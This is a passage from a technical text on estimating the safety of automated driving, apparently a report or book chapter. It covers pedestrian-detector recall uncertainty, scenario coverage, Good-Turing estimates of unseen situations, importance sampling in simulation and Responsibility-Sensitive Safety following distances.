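uncertainty = 2 / (passes + failures + 2).

With 39,800 passes and 200 failures, the uncertainty is only 0.00005. If the developers don't fully trust the evidence, they multiply the belief and disbelief by their degree of trust in it and add the remainder to the uncertainty. The expected recall is the belief plus half the uncertainty, because this method treats a pass and a failure as equally likely where there is no evidence.

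Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector put their trust in the labels at 99.5 per cent, and their trust that the data represent the road at 99 per cent. Together these give a trust of 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.985, so

belief ≈ 0.9801, disbelief ≈ 0.0049, uncertainty ≈ 0.0150,

expected recall ≈ 0.9801 + 0.0150 / 2 = 0.9876.

The doubts lower the expected recall from 99.5 to 98.76 per cent, which is still above the required 98 per cent. But the lower limit of the 95 per cent interval falls from 99.4 to about 96.3 per cent, which is below the requirement. After this discount, the uncertainty is 0.015, the same as for a fully trusted test with only about 131 cases. Even with millions more images of the same quality, it would stay at 0.015 until someone improved the labels or the sampling.

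This is a useful warning, but the 98.76 per cent rests on the assumption that half of the uncertainty should count as failures. Counting all of it as failures would give a recall of 98.0 per cent, and counting none of it would give 99.5. The discount also pulls the expected recall towards 50 per cent whatever the reason for the doubt, so it lowers a high recall even when label errors have made the detector look worse than it is. A second team could instead relabel a random sample of the images, which would show the size and direction of the error.

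For the construction-site signs, Herd and Burton derive one trust value from how well the network's confidence values match its actual accuracy. This lowers the bottom of the interval from 95.6 to 94 per cent. They then discount the result according to the share of specified combinations of conditions, such as rain at night on a wet road, that the test data cover. With 99 per cent coverage the interval starts at 91 per cent, and with 90 per cent coverage it starts at 70 per cent. However, a single image is enough to cover a combination, and high coverage doesn't mean that the combinations occur as often in the data as on the road. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further empirical work is needed to find out how well these intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty.

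### Separate estimates for separate situations

A single recall figure can also hide a situation in which the detector fails badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. They tried this with a widely used type of object detector and a public collection of driving images. For the people in the test images, they report:

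| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure looks precise because it comes from almost 25,000 people, but it is badly wrong for fog at dawn or dusk. The estimate for fog is also very uncertain, since an ordinary 95 per cent interval for 5 out of 22 is about 8 to 45 per cent. Herd and colleagues recommend that developers either collect more data in such a situation or keep the car out of it.

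To calculate overall recall, they weight the recall in each situation by how often that situation occurs. This again gives 65.3 per cent, because the weights come from the same images. The uncertainty is about 21 times as large as before, because it now includes uncertainty about recall in the poorly tested situations and about how often each situation occurs. Different weights would also change the estimate. Fewer than one in a thousand people in this collection appear in fog at dawn or dusk. If one in ten did on some coastal road, the overall recall there would be about 61 per cent.

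The method can also update its estimates with data from cars in use. If the car estimates an 80 per cent probability of rain and the detector misses someone, 0.8 of the miss counts towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather. Mistaking one situation for another makes the estimates too optimistic where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, the estimated recall in fog rose visibly.

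Within each situation, the method still assumes independent cases and a roughly constant failure rate. Finer divisions make a constant rate more plausible but leave less data for each situation. Five types of weather and three times of day give 15 situations. Adding four types of road and three degrees of concealment gives 180 situations with an average of 137 people each, and many rare ones would have none.

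### Dividing the input space into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space much more finely. For a camera, this space contains every possible image. They make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on an earlier observation that, in image collections, images with different correct labels are always at least a certain pixel distance apart. If the cells are smaller than that distance, one labelled image is enough to label its whole cell.

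The next step is to estimate how often each cell occurs in use, by smoothing out the distribution of the collected data. The assessors then draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model misclassifies. The probability of misclassifying the next input is

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the misclassification rate inside that cell. Suppose there are only three cells, with 70, 29 and 1 per cent of the inputs, and misclassification rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 20 per cent. Then λ is about 0.4 per cent, and the rarest cell contributes almost half of it. The method also carries the uncertainty of each estimate through to an upper confidence limit for λ.

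This approach tests inputs close to each data point as well as the point itself. Zhao and colleagues insist on comparing the outputs with the correct label, because a check for stability alone would pass a useless model that labelled every image "dog".

They demonstrate the method on points in a square, which they divide into 250 × 250 cells. In most real problems some cells contain no data, and the assessors then take the model's own most frequent answer in such a cell as the correct label. If the model is consistently wrong there, the method counts no errors. Dong and colleagues report that, in their extended version of the method, the model misclassified 1.8 per cent of the test points in the square, but the method put λ at 0.49 per cent, with an upper limit hardly higher. Both figures estimate the same probability if the data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes. The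 rule for empty cells may partly explain the difference. Dong and colleagues call this rule a strong assumption if there are regions where the model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label more data there.

Images produce far more cells. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so even three levels of brightness per pixel would give 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random selection of cells around real images. For an underwater robot, they reduced colour images of 256 × 256 pixels to eight numbers each. The result then also depends on whether the compression keeps everything that matters. On a standard collection of tiny photographs, testing each cell took almost seven seconds, so a million cells would take 78 days on the same equipment.

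Experiments by Dong and colleagues also show why stability alone is a poor target. They trained a small wheeled robot to recognise five kinds of sign, then retrained it to resist small changes in the image. Its average precision, a common measure of detection quality, fell from 0.98 to 0.81. They warn that such a loss can make the model less reliable overall, even though it is more stable.

### What a mathematical proof can establish

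Formal verification can rule out failures completely, including rare ones that random sampling from a cell can miss. It usually proves that no change below a given size will alter the network's output for a given image. For example, it might prove that the detector still finds a particular pedestrian if the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 1 per cent. This guarantee is much stronger than a test result, but it covers only one image and small changes to it. Dong and colleagues note that the region covered by a proof is normally smaller than one of their cells.

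Such proofs are hard because of how networks calculate. A common type of unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An exact method may have to consider both possibilities for every unit whose sign can change, and 100 such units already allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Faster methods calculate limits for each layer instead, but these can be too loose to prove a true property. Tools in the annual competition VNN-COMP have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for very small changes to the image. Large inputs add to the difficulty, and the detector in the CUBICS experiment takes in over three million numbers per image. Burton and Herd judged in 2023 that verification could realistically cover only a small part of the input space or a simplified version of it.

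The other obstacle, which a faster computer would not remove, is the missing specification described in the first section. To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that determines whether any given array of pixels shows a pedestrian. Anyone who had such a formula could use it instead of the network. The formula would have to count a person in a carnival costume as a pedestrian, but not a reflection in a shop window. Checking that the network's output is stable around labelled images is a substitute for this formula, but any errors in the labels carry over. Burton and Herd suggest a less demanding requirement, such as detecting all obstacles, human or not. This avoids some of the difficulty, but the car may still need to know whether an obstacle could step into the road.

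Proofs can be more useful for the ordinary software around the network. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) consider detectors that find a pedestrian but place the box inaccurately. Developers commonly score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. If the height is correct, a box that cuts off a fifth of the person's width scores 0.8, and so does one that contains the whole person but is a quarter too wide. Only the first could make the car pass too close to the person. Cheng and colleagues therefore tie the measure to the safety goal and add a conservative processing step after the network. They express that step's effectiveness as formal proof obligations.

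Enlarging every box is a simple example of such a step. If the network's box never falls more than 20 pixels short of the person's edge, adding 20 pixels on every side always covers the whole person. Engineers can prove this. But they still need evidence from tests that the box never falls more than 20 pixels short, and that evidence has all the problems described above.

### Why an average miss rate is not a safety measure

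Even a perfectly known miss rate would not determine the risk, because an average gives every miss the same weight, whether the person is 100 metres away on the pavement or 15 metres ahead in the car's lane. Si, Krini and colleagues point out in their work on reliability measures for pedestrian detection that the quality criteria of computer vision do not account for safety.

Suppose that 10 of the 200 misses in the test involve people close in front of the car. The developers retrain the detector, and the misses fall to 150, but 30 now involve people close in front. Recall has risen from 99.5 to 99.6 per cent, even though the most dangerous kind of miss has tripled. The car's speed matters too. If the car detects someone half a second late, it travels less than a metre in that time at walking pace, but almost ten metres at 70 km/h.

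The duration of a miss can matter even more. Take two detectors that process ten images per second and both miss 0.5 per cent of images. The first misses single images at random, so the chance of ten misses in a row is about 10⁻²³, and the car loses a tenth of a second now and then. The second detects 199 people in every image and misses the 200th throughout the car's approach. With the first section's figures for people stepping into the lane, collisions and injuries, the second detector contributes

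10⁻⁴ × 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour,

which is two-thirds of the limit for the traffic-jam system with a safety factor of two. The first detector contributes practically nothing, although the two have the same recall.

To estimate the rate of injuries, developers therefore need to count encounters in which the detector found the person too late, given the distance and speed. This leaves them with far less data, because the 40,000 video frames in the earlier example contain only 400 encounters. Even if the detector had found everyone in time, developers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than one encounter in 133. For the vehicle stopped between two lanes, BMW's engineers needed a failure rate of one in two million.

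## Estimating the risk from situations nobody has thought of or tested

Developers can't adjust a measured miss rate to account for kinds of encounter they have never recorded. ISO 21448 still requires tests with "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", as Betschinske and colleagues put it, and this space includes scenarios the developers don't know of. Developers must therefore argue that a finite set of scenarios can represent all the others, or estimate how much the set leaves out.

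### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity. For example, the car drives at 20 to 50 km/h, and the pedestrian steps out 5 to 60 metres ahead and walks at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as 37 km/h, 22 metres and 1.4 metres per second.

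Engineers can run only concrete scenarios as tests, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them. Even the three numbers above do not fully specify what happens, because the pedestrian might hesitate halfway across. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix a list of attributes from those that fix everyone's exact path.

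Rounding the values makes the number of situations finite but still unmanageable. Suppose engineers describe the crossing by ten attributes, including the light, the rain, the pedestrian's clothing and the position of parked cars, and allow only five values for each. There are then 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A single computer running one simulation per second would need 113 days to test them all. With twenty attributes there are 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, combinations, which would take the same computer about three million years.

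Engineers could instead make sure that every pair of attribute values occurs in at least one test. Twenty attributes with five values each have only 4,750 pairs, and since one test covers 190 of them, a few dozen well-chosen tests can be enough. But these tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet road and dark clothing. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* concludes that exhaustive scenario testing is as infeasible as testing by distance. Developers therefore need a criterion for sufficient coverage that everyone involved accepts.

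### One test for a whole class

Developers who test a small fraction of the combinations and draw conclusions about the rest assume that the car behaves similarly within a class of scenarios. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) divide the possible inputs into blocks and expect "similar" behaviour within each block.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the premise more exactly in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They assume that a car that passes a test with certain values will very probably pass any test with values close enough to these. The harder the test, the closer the values have to be. Their example is another vehicle cutting in ahead of the car, described by its distance and relative speed. They grade each case by how hard the car has to brake,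 and leave out cases that need almost no reaction and cases where a collision is unavoidable. For this example, they also assume a probability of 1 that no failure is hidden near a passed test. A pass then counts as proof for all nearby values, so much of the confidence comes from the assumption.

The premise is reasonable for braking, since a car that can stop for a vehicle 20 metres ahead can normally also stop for one 25 metres ahead. It is much less reasonable for a learned detector, whose failures need not follow categories that people recognise. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) shows a detector missing one person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. A test engineer would probably have put both in the same class as any other visible pedestrian. His team also found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Koopman's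 *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains that the system's developers had apparently not trained it in rain or around construction zones.

Suppose one pedestrian in 200 stands in front of a light pole, and the detector misses every pedestrian who does. Ten tests with randomly chosen pedestrians have a 95 per cent chance of including none of these cases. If the engineers treat ten passes as proof that the detector works for all pedestrians, they overlook a miss rate of 0.5 per cent.

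Engineers can avoid assuming that the car behaves alike within each class by drawing many more encounters at random from the class. If the detector misses none in 600, they can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate in that class is below 0.5 per cent, whatever the class contains. But this is the zero-failure rule again, so a stronger claim needs more tests. Developers save a large amount of testing only if the assumption is true.

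Situations in the same class can also require different actions from the car. In one of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct action depends on how they are combined.

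Testing only difficult situations can also miss much of the risk. Liu and colleagues themselves cite a study in which over 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. This doesn't show that ordinary driving is especially dangerous, since most driving is ordinary.

Tests that work for one version of the software may not work for the next. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others and gets too close to one of them. A more cautious version stays in its lane in the same situation, so the test no longer checks how it changes lanes. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt therefore argue that each new system needs newly derived tests. They consider replaying recorded drives generally equivalent to random testing.

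### Counting what the recordings have missed

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain and whether they cover all relevant aspects of the driving data. For example, the first kind of measure would show a gap if the domain includes snow but the database has no scenario with snow, and the second would show one if the recordings contain many motorcycles but the database has none.

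Both kinds work with aspects that somebody has already listed, so a database could have 100 per cent coverage and still contain no scenario in which someone carries a mirror across the road. De Gelder and colleagues treat completeness, meaning whether the recordings contain every relevant detail of the domain, as a separate question. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding to their scenario collections but have no reliable way to tell when they have enough.

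Hauer and colleagues estimate how many recordings are enough by treating the task like collecting a full set of football stickers, which mathematicians call the coupon collector's problem. To the known scenario types and their frequencies, they add an imaginary, unrecorded type with an assumed frequency. A computer draws types at random until each has come up, and repeats this many times. The results show how many recordings are needed for, say, a 99 per cent chance of seeing every type, including the imaginary one. If developers have more recordings than this and have found no further type, they conclude that no type as frequent as the imaginary one is missing.

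Hauer and colleagues invent a motorway example with 45 known types and give the imaginary type a frequency of 1 in 10,000. This requires 46,561 recordings, so 50,000 are enough. A type ten times rarer requires roughly half a million, so the developers have to keep recording.

When the missing type is much rarer than the known ones, this is almost the same calculation as the zero-failure rule:

−ln(0.01) / 0.0001 ≈ 46,052 recordings.

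The difficulty is deciding how rare a scenario type must be before it no longer matters. Suppose a car meets 20 scenarios an hour. A type that makes up 1 in 100,000 scenarios then occurs about once every 5,000 hours. If one occurrence in 100 causes a severe injury, this type alone causes 2 × 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour, 13 times the human benchmark in the traffic-jam example. To rule out every type that could exceed the benchmark by itself, even one that always causes severe injury, developers would need about 31 million hours of recordings, as many hours as a zero-failure test at 99 per cent confidence requires.

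The advantage of recording over such a test is that human drivers can collect the data, and the data remain useful when the software changes. However, Hauer and colleagues assume independent recordings from sufficiently varied places, and warn that driving more in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. The number of types also depends on how an algorithm or a person groups the recordings. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the method to motorway driving, where the guarantee again covers only categories above the chosen frequency.

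Even if developers have recorded every type that makes up at least 1 in 10,000 encounters, they may have missed many rarer ones. Suppose there are 1,000 types that each make up 1 in 100,000 encounters. After 50,000 recordings, developers will have missed about 600 of them, which together account for 0.6 per cent of encounters.

The Good-Turing estimate gives this total directly. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on breaking the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. In its simplest form, it is

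chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / encounters recorded.

If developers have recorded 10,000 encounters and 30 of them are of types seen only once, the next encounter has about a 30 / 10,000 = 0.3 per cent chance of being of a new type. This is because an encounter removed at random from the recordings has exactly a 0.3 per cent chance of being of a type that doesn't appear among the other 9,999, and the chance is nearly the same for the next encounter on the road. In the example with 1,000 rare types, about 303 would appear exactly once in the 50,000 recordings, and 303 / 50,000 gives the correct 0.6 per cent.

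The estimate needs no assumption about how many types exist or how their frequencies are distributed. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations, so with 10,000 encounters the bias is very small. Chance variation in the count of 30 matters more, and plausible values range from about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent because of it.

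The encounters have to be independent draws from the roads where the car will drive. If all 30 unusual encounters come from one carnival parade, the 0.3 per cent is a poor estimate for an ordinary week. The result also depends on how finely developers define a type. With only 45 broad types, they will probably find none that occurs only once, and the estimate is zero. If they include the colour of every parked car, almost every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. For safety, each type should group encounters in which the car behaves alike, but nobody knows exactly what those types are for a learned function.

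A single recording of a situation type is also weak evidence that the car can handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach to estimate the total probability of situation types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Developers who want at least 20 examples of each type could then estimate how much driving involves types with fewer than 20.

These figures don't measure how harmful a new type is, so the same count of 30 types seen once is compatible with very different risks. At 20 encounters an hour, a 0.3 per cent chance of meeting a new type means one about every 17 hours. If one in a million encounters with new types causes a severe injury, they contribute 6 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, less than half the traffic-jam benchmark. If one in 1,000 does, they contribute 6 × 10⁻⁵, or 400 times the benchmark.

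Developers could learn a little more by testing the car on those 30 encounters, as long as they haven't trained it on them. The encounters are a rough sample of new types. Even if the car handles all 30 correctly, the developers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than about one in ten such encounters.

### Very many rare surprises

Developers often find failures by driving, then fix them and drive on. Koopman's objection is that this may hardly reduce the risk. He compares two cars that each have an unsafe surprise once in a million miles on average, and gives both a billion miles of testing:

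| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Different surprises that exist | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between repeats of the same surprise | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of them seen in the test | Practically all | About 1 per cent |
| Average distance between surprises after fixing those seen | Very long, if all the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |

Each team sees about 1,000 surprises and may work equally hard on fixing them, but the first could solve its problem while the second improves its car by 1 per cent. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work against so many rare surprises, which statisticians call a heavy tail. He has since added that retraining doesn't always correct even a known failure.

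Only data can show whether real traffic resembles the second case, and Koopman himself put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in 2018. Developers can check by using the Good-Turing estimate, which requires counting how many surprises in their own failure records occurred only once. In the first case, almost every surprise in the test will have occurred several times, whereas in the second about 99 per cent will have occurred only once, so about 99 per cent of future surprises will be new. To count them, developers have to decide when two failures are the same, which is difficult if they don't know why the network failed.

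One reply is that risk is frequency multiplied by severity, so it doesn't depend only on the number of surprises. A general measure can make many surprises less harmful at once. In the second case, fixing the 1,000 surprises seen removes about 1 per cent of the risk. Driving more slowly near parked cars might halve the chance of injury in all the surprises that happen there, including those nobody has seen.

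The stopping-distance formula from the argument about contracts gives 19 metres for a car to stop from 50 km/h but only 8.5 metres from 30 km/h, assuming half a second of delay and braking at 8 m/s². The slower car can therefore stop in time for anything that appears 12 metres ahead, whether a child, a dog or a person in costume, even if the developers never listed it.

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) build a method on this idea in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*. They consider it "intractable" and "unnecessary" to list every situation when setting safety goals. Instead, they classify the possible incidents, for example collisions with pedestrians or cyclists below or above 10 km/h, and set a maximum frequency for each class. Every possible incident belongs to some class, so the list of classes is complete by definition. The car can meet the limits by avoiding danger as well as reacting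 to it. If it detects that its brakes are weaker than usual, for example, it can drive more slowly and keep a larger distance.

This solves the problem of writing complete safety goals, but developers still have to show that the car meets them. They can't estimate how often the car will hit pedestrians at more than 10 km/h without considering the situations in which it might, and Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of this complexity remains for the later design work. General caution doesn't help if the detector outputs nothing and the car never brakes, and Liu and colleagues warn that braking earlier or harder than other drivers expect can cause rear-end collisions.

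Koopman agrees that risk matters more than frequency. He argues that robotaxis currently need remote human assistants for unusual situations, but the car has to detect when it needs help. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations.

### Accelerated testing in simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much more often than they occur on the road. To recover the real crash rate, engineers have to correct for this. In importance sampling, they multiply each simulated crash by a weight:

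crash rate ≈ (1 / n) × sum over crashes of P(x) / q(x).

Here n is the number of tests, P(x) is the probability of the simulated events in normal traffic, and q(x) is their probability in the accelerated simulation.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of 10,000 normal encounters and leads to a crash one time in 100. The true crash rate is then one in a million encounters. Engineers make the cut-in happen in half of all tests, so they weight each resulting crash by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 tests, they see about 500 cut-ins and five crashes, and estimate the crash rate as 5 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶. With normal traffic, they would have needed a million tests to see one crash on average.

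Real traffic is harder, because many vehicles act at every moment and engineers don't know in advance which actions will lead to a crash. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose those actions in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Most simulated vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one vehicle do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. They trained the network only on data from safety-critical moments, because the uneventful driving in between would have obscured what it needed to learn.

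They first tested a simulated car on 400-metre drives along a two-lane motorway. To estimate its crash rate to within 30 per cent, they needed 190 million drives in normal traffic, but on average only 91,000 with the trained vehicles. The car crashed in 0.32 per cent of the drives with the trained vehicles, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the estimates agreed with the rate in normal traffic, which was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per drive, or one crash in about 2.5 million kilometres. They also agreed on the types and severity of crashes.

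Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision that would have required more than 20 million tests in normal traffic. This is among the largest reductions in testing demonstrated in this field.

The researchers call the estimate unbiased because its expected value equals the crash rate in their simulation of normal traffic. That value equals the crash rate on the road only if the simulation accurately represents real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as in the simulator, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be half the true rate, however many tests the engineers run. The margin of 30 per cent doesn't include this error.

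The study varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or the light. On the test tracks, the other vehicles were virtual, so the car's real sensors never had to detect them. Developers can therefore learn more from the results about how the car reacts to traffic than about how often a camera misses a pedestrian at night.

Weighting also requires that every situation in which the car could crash has some chance of occurring in the simulation. If the simulator contains no mirrors, for example, weighting cannot account for the risk of crashes involving a mirror on the road.

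Liu and colleagues, whose team includes several of the 2023 researchers, describe how they calibrate such a simulator. Simulated vehicles sometimes fail to notice one of their six nearest neighbours for a while, which leads to crashes. The researchers run the simulation, compare the mix of crash types with accident statistics, adjust the error probabilities and repeat. In each round they assume that crashes increase in proportion to the errors that cause them.

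This is a useful check, but different combinations of errors could produce the same mixture of crashes. The statistics also come mainly from human drivers, and other people may behave differently around an automated car. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes biases in existing simulations of dangerous traffic, including in how road users behave and move and how often situations occur. It proposes guiding the simulation with records of real crashes. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* said that AI-generated critical scenarios can be unrealistic, and that the realism of simulated camera images and lidar data is hard to judge.

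The method may also be slow to reveal failures specific to learned functions. Liu and colleagues identify critical moments by estimating how likely a human-like driver is to crash. If the learned function fails where a person would have no difficulty, the simulator doesn't make that moment more frequent. The estimate can still be unbiased, but the failure will appear about as rarely as in normal traffic.

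### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Developers can also search for failures without calculating a crash rate. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) presents a method for choosing which images to examine when there isn't time to examine them all. RISC stands for "risk-informed slice coverage", and a slice is a group of images with a known difficulty, such as low light or pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. A language model proposes slices, and engineers review them and give each a weight. A program scores every image by adding the weights of its slices, and the engineers examine the images with the highest scores.

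Hüger, who works at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, tried this with a small pedestrian detector and 1,000 street images. He selected 200 images in each of three ways. An image counted as a critical failure if it belonged to at least one slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it.

| Selection | Images with a critical failure | Share of all pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
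| Random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple rules written by a person | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Highest risk scores | 98.5% | 87.3% |

Risk-based selection found critical failures in 197 of 200 images, compared with 68 for random selection. This gives engineers many more examples to study, but the gain comes mainly from leaving out images that, by definition, could not count as critical failures. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice and so could not count. A random selection of 200 would contain about 73 images that could, and 68 is roughly nine in ten of those.

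The share of pedestrians missed was lower in the images with the highest risk scores. The program recognises hidden or distant pedestrians partly from the detector's own output, so it tends to select images in which the detector has found somebody. An image in which the detector misses everyone may get a score of zero, although it could show the most dangerous kind of failure. The collection also had only two images of night scenes and three with glare, too few to examine properly.

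Hüger says that the numbers measure how productive the search was and are not unbiased estimates of the detector's performance. Engineers cannot turn the 98.5 per cent into a failure rate for ordinary driving by weighting the results, because images with lower scores had no chance of selection. Importance sampling allows such a correction because engineers know how much more likely they have made each situation.

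Other search methods have the same limit. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one language model to invent scenarios and another to criticise them. They then run the scenarios in simulation and generate more like those that cause trouble. They report finding more hazards than with simpler generation methods. Their approach can turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, but it doesn't show how often any of them happens.

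When a search stops finding failures, the car may have become safer, or the search may keep producing variations on problems the developers have already fixed. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the sample represents real traffic and includes high-risk cases. Hüger suggests combining risk-based selection with random controls. Only the results on the random cases would support a claim about the failure rate.

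## Limiting the learned function with fixed safety rules and runtime checks

Developers can list fewer scenarios if they limit what the car may do in every situation. In one common design, a learned function proposes a path, and a much simpler program rejects any path that breaks a fixed safety rule. Engineers can verify the simpler program by conventional methods. For BMW's traffic-jam system, Werling and colleagues assume that the safety checks and the brake vote work exactly as specified because they are simple.

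### A minimum following distance

The most ambitious rules of this kind are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from five common-sense rules: a driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, should take care where visibility is limited, and should avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. They turn these rules into formulas that each cover two road users. In traffic with 20 other vehicles, the car calculates how much each one limits its acceleration and obeys the strictest limit, so nobody has to list the possible arrangements of 20 vehicles.

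To avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, a car needs a safe following distance. In the worst case that RSS considers, the vehicle ahead brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating, and the car behind then brakes only gently. The minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

where

- v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the vehicle ahead,
- ρ is the response time of the car behind,
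- a is the most it accelerates during that time,
- b is the least it brakes afterwards, and
- B is the most the vehicle ahead brakes.

The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the vehicle ahead covers before it stops. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 m/s². Then

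d = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres.

If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 125 metres. If its software uses 4 m/s² by mistake and keeps a gap of 83 metres, the car would, in the worst case, hit the stopped vehicle ahead at 57 km/h.

The car also cannot determine how hard the vehicle ahead is able to brake. If that vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 94 metres. Developers could cover every case by setting B infinitely high, which treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, but the car would then need 139 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. They observe that motorway drivers often keep less than 45 metres at this speed. Other drivers would probably keep moving into even an 83-metre gap.

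### What the proof covers

When the distance becomes too short, RSS allows the car to accelerate by at most a during its response time, then requires it to brake by at least b until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Before two cars can collide, the distance between them must first become too short, and at that moment this response can still just prevent the collision. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes too short, so it holds for a drive of any length.

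RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. A situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this test. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the rule for following another car in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and a way to carry such proofs over to working code.

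A proof can also expose mistakes that tests would probably miss. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that passes a roadside pedestrian too fast to stop. Nothing goes wrong unless the pedestrian steps out, so most test drives would not reveal the bad decision.

RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. It can't protect a car in the middle lane with vehicles on all sides if one of them swerves into it. RSS also lets developers assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked bus will not jump out in front of the car. This may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but children do run out from behind parked vehicles, and their injuries count toward an acceptance criterion measured in injuries per hour. A slower car would have prevented some of these injuries, so developers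 can't dismiss them all as unavoidable.

RSS similarly assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that vehicle swerves around a stopped car at the last moment, the automated car may hit the stopped car without breaking any rule. BMW's main example is a situation much like this that occurs once in 50 hours.

Krook and colleagues connect proofs to residual risk by giving each assumption a maximum rate at which it may be false. If no collision can happen while all the assumptions hold, the collision rate can't exceed the sum of these rates. Suppose that, at a critical moment, the vehicle ahead brakes harder than assumed once in 10 million hours, the car's own brakes are too weak once in 100 million hours, and perception misses the vehicle ahead once in a million hours. The upper limit is then

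10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour,

and perception accounts for 90 per cent of it.

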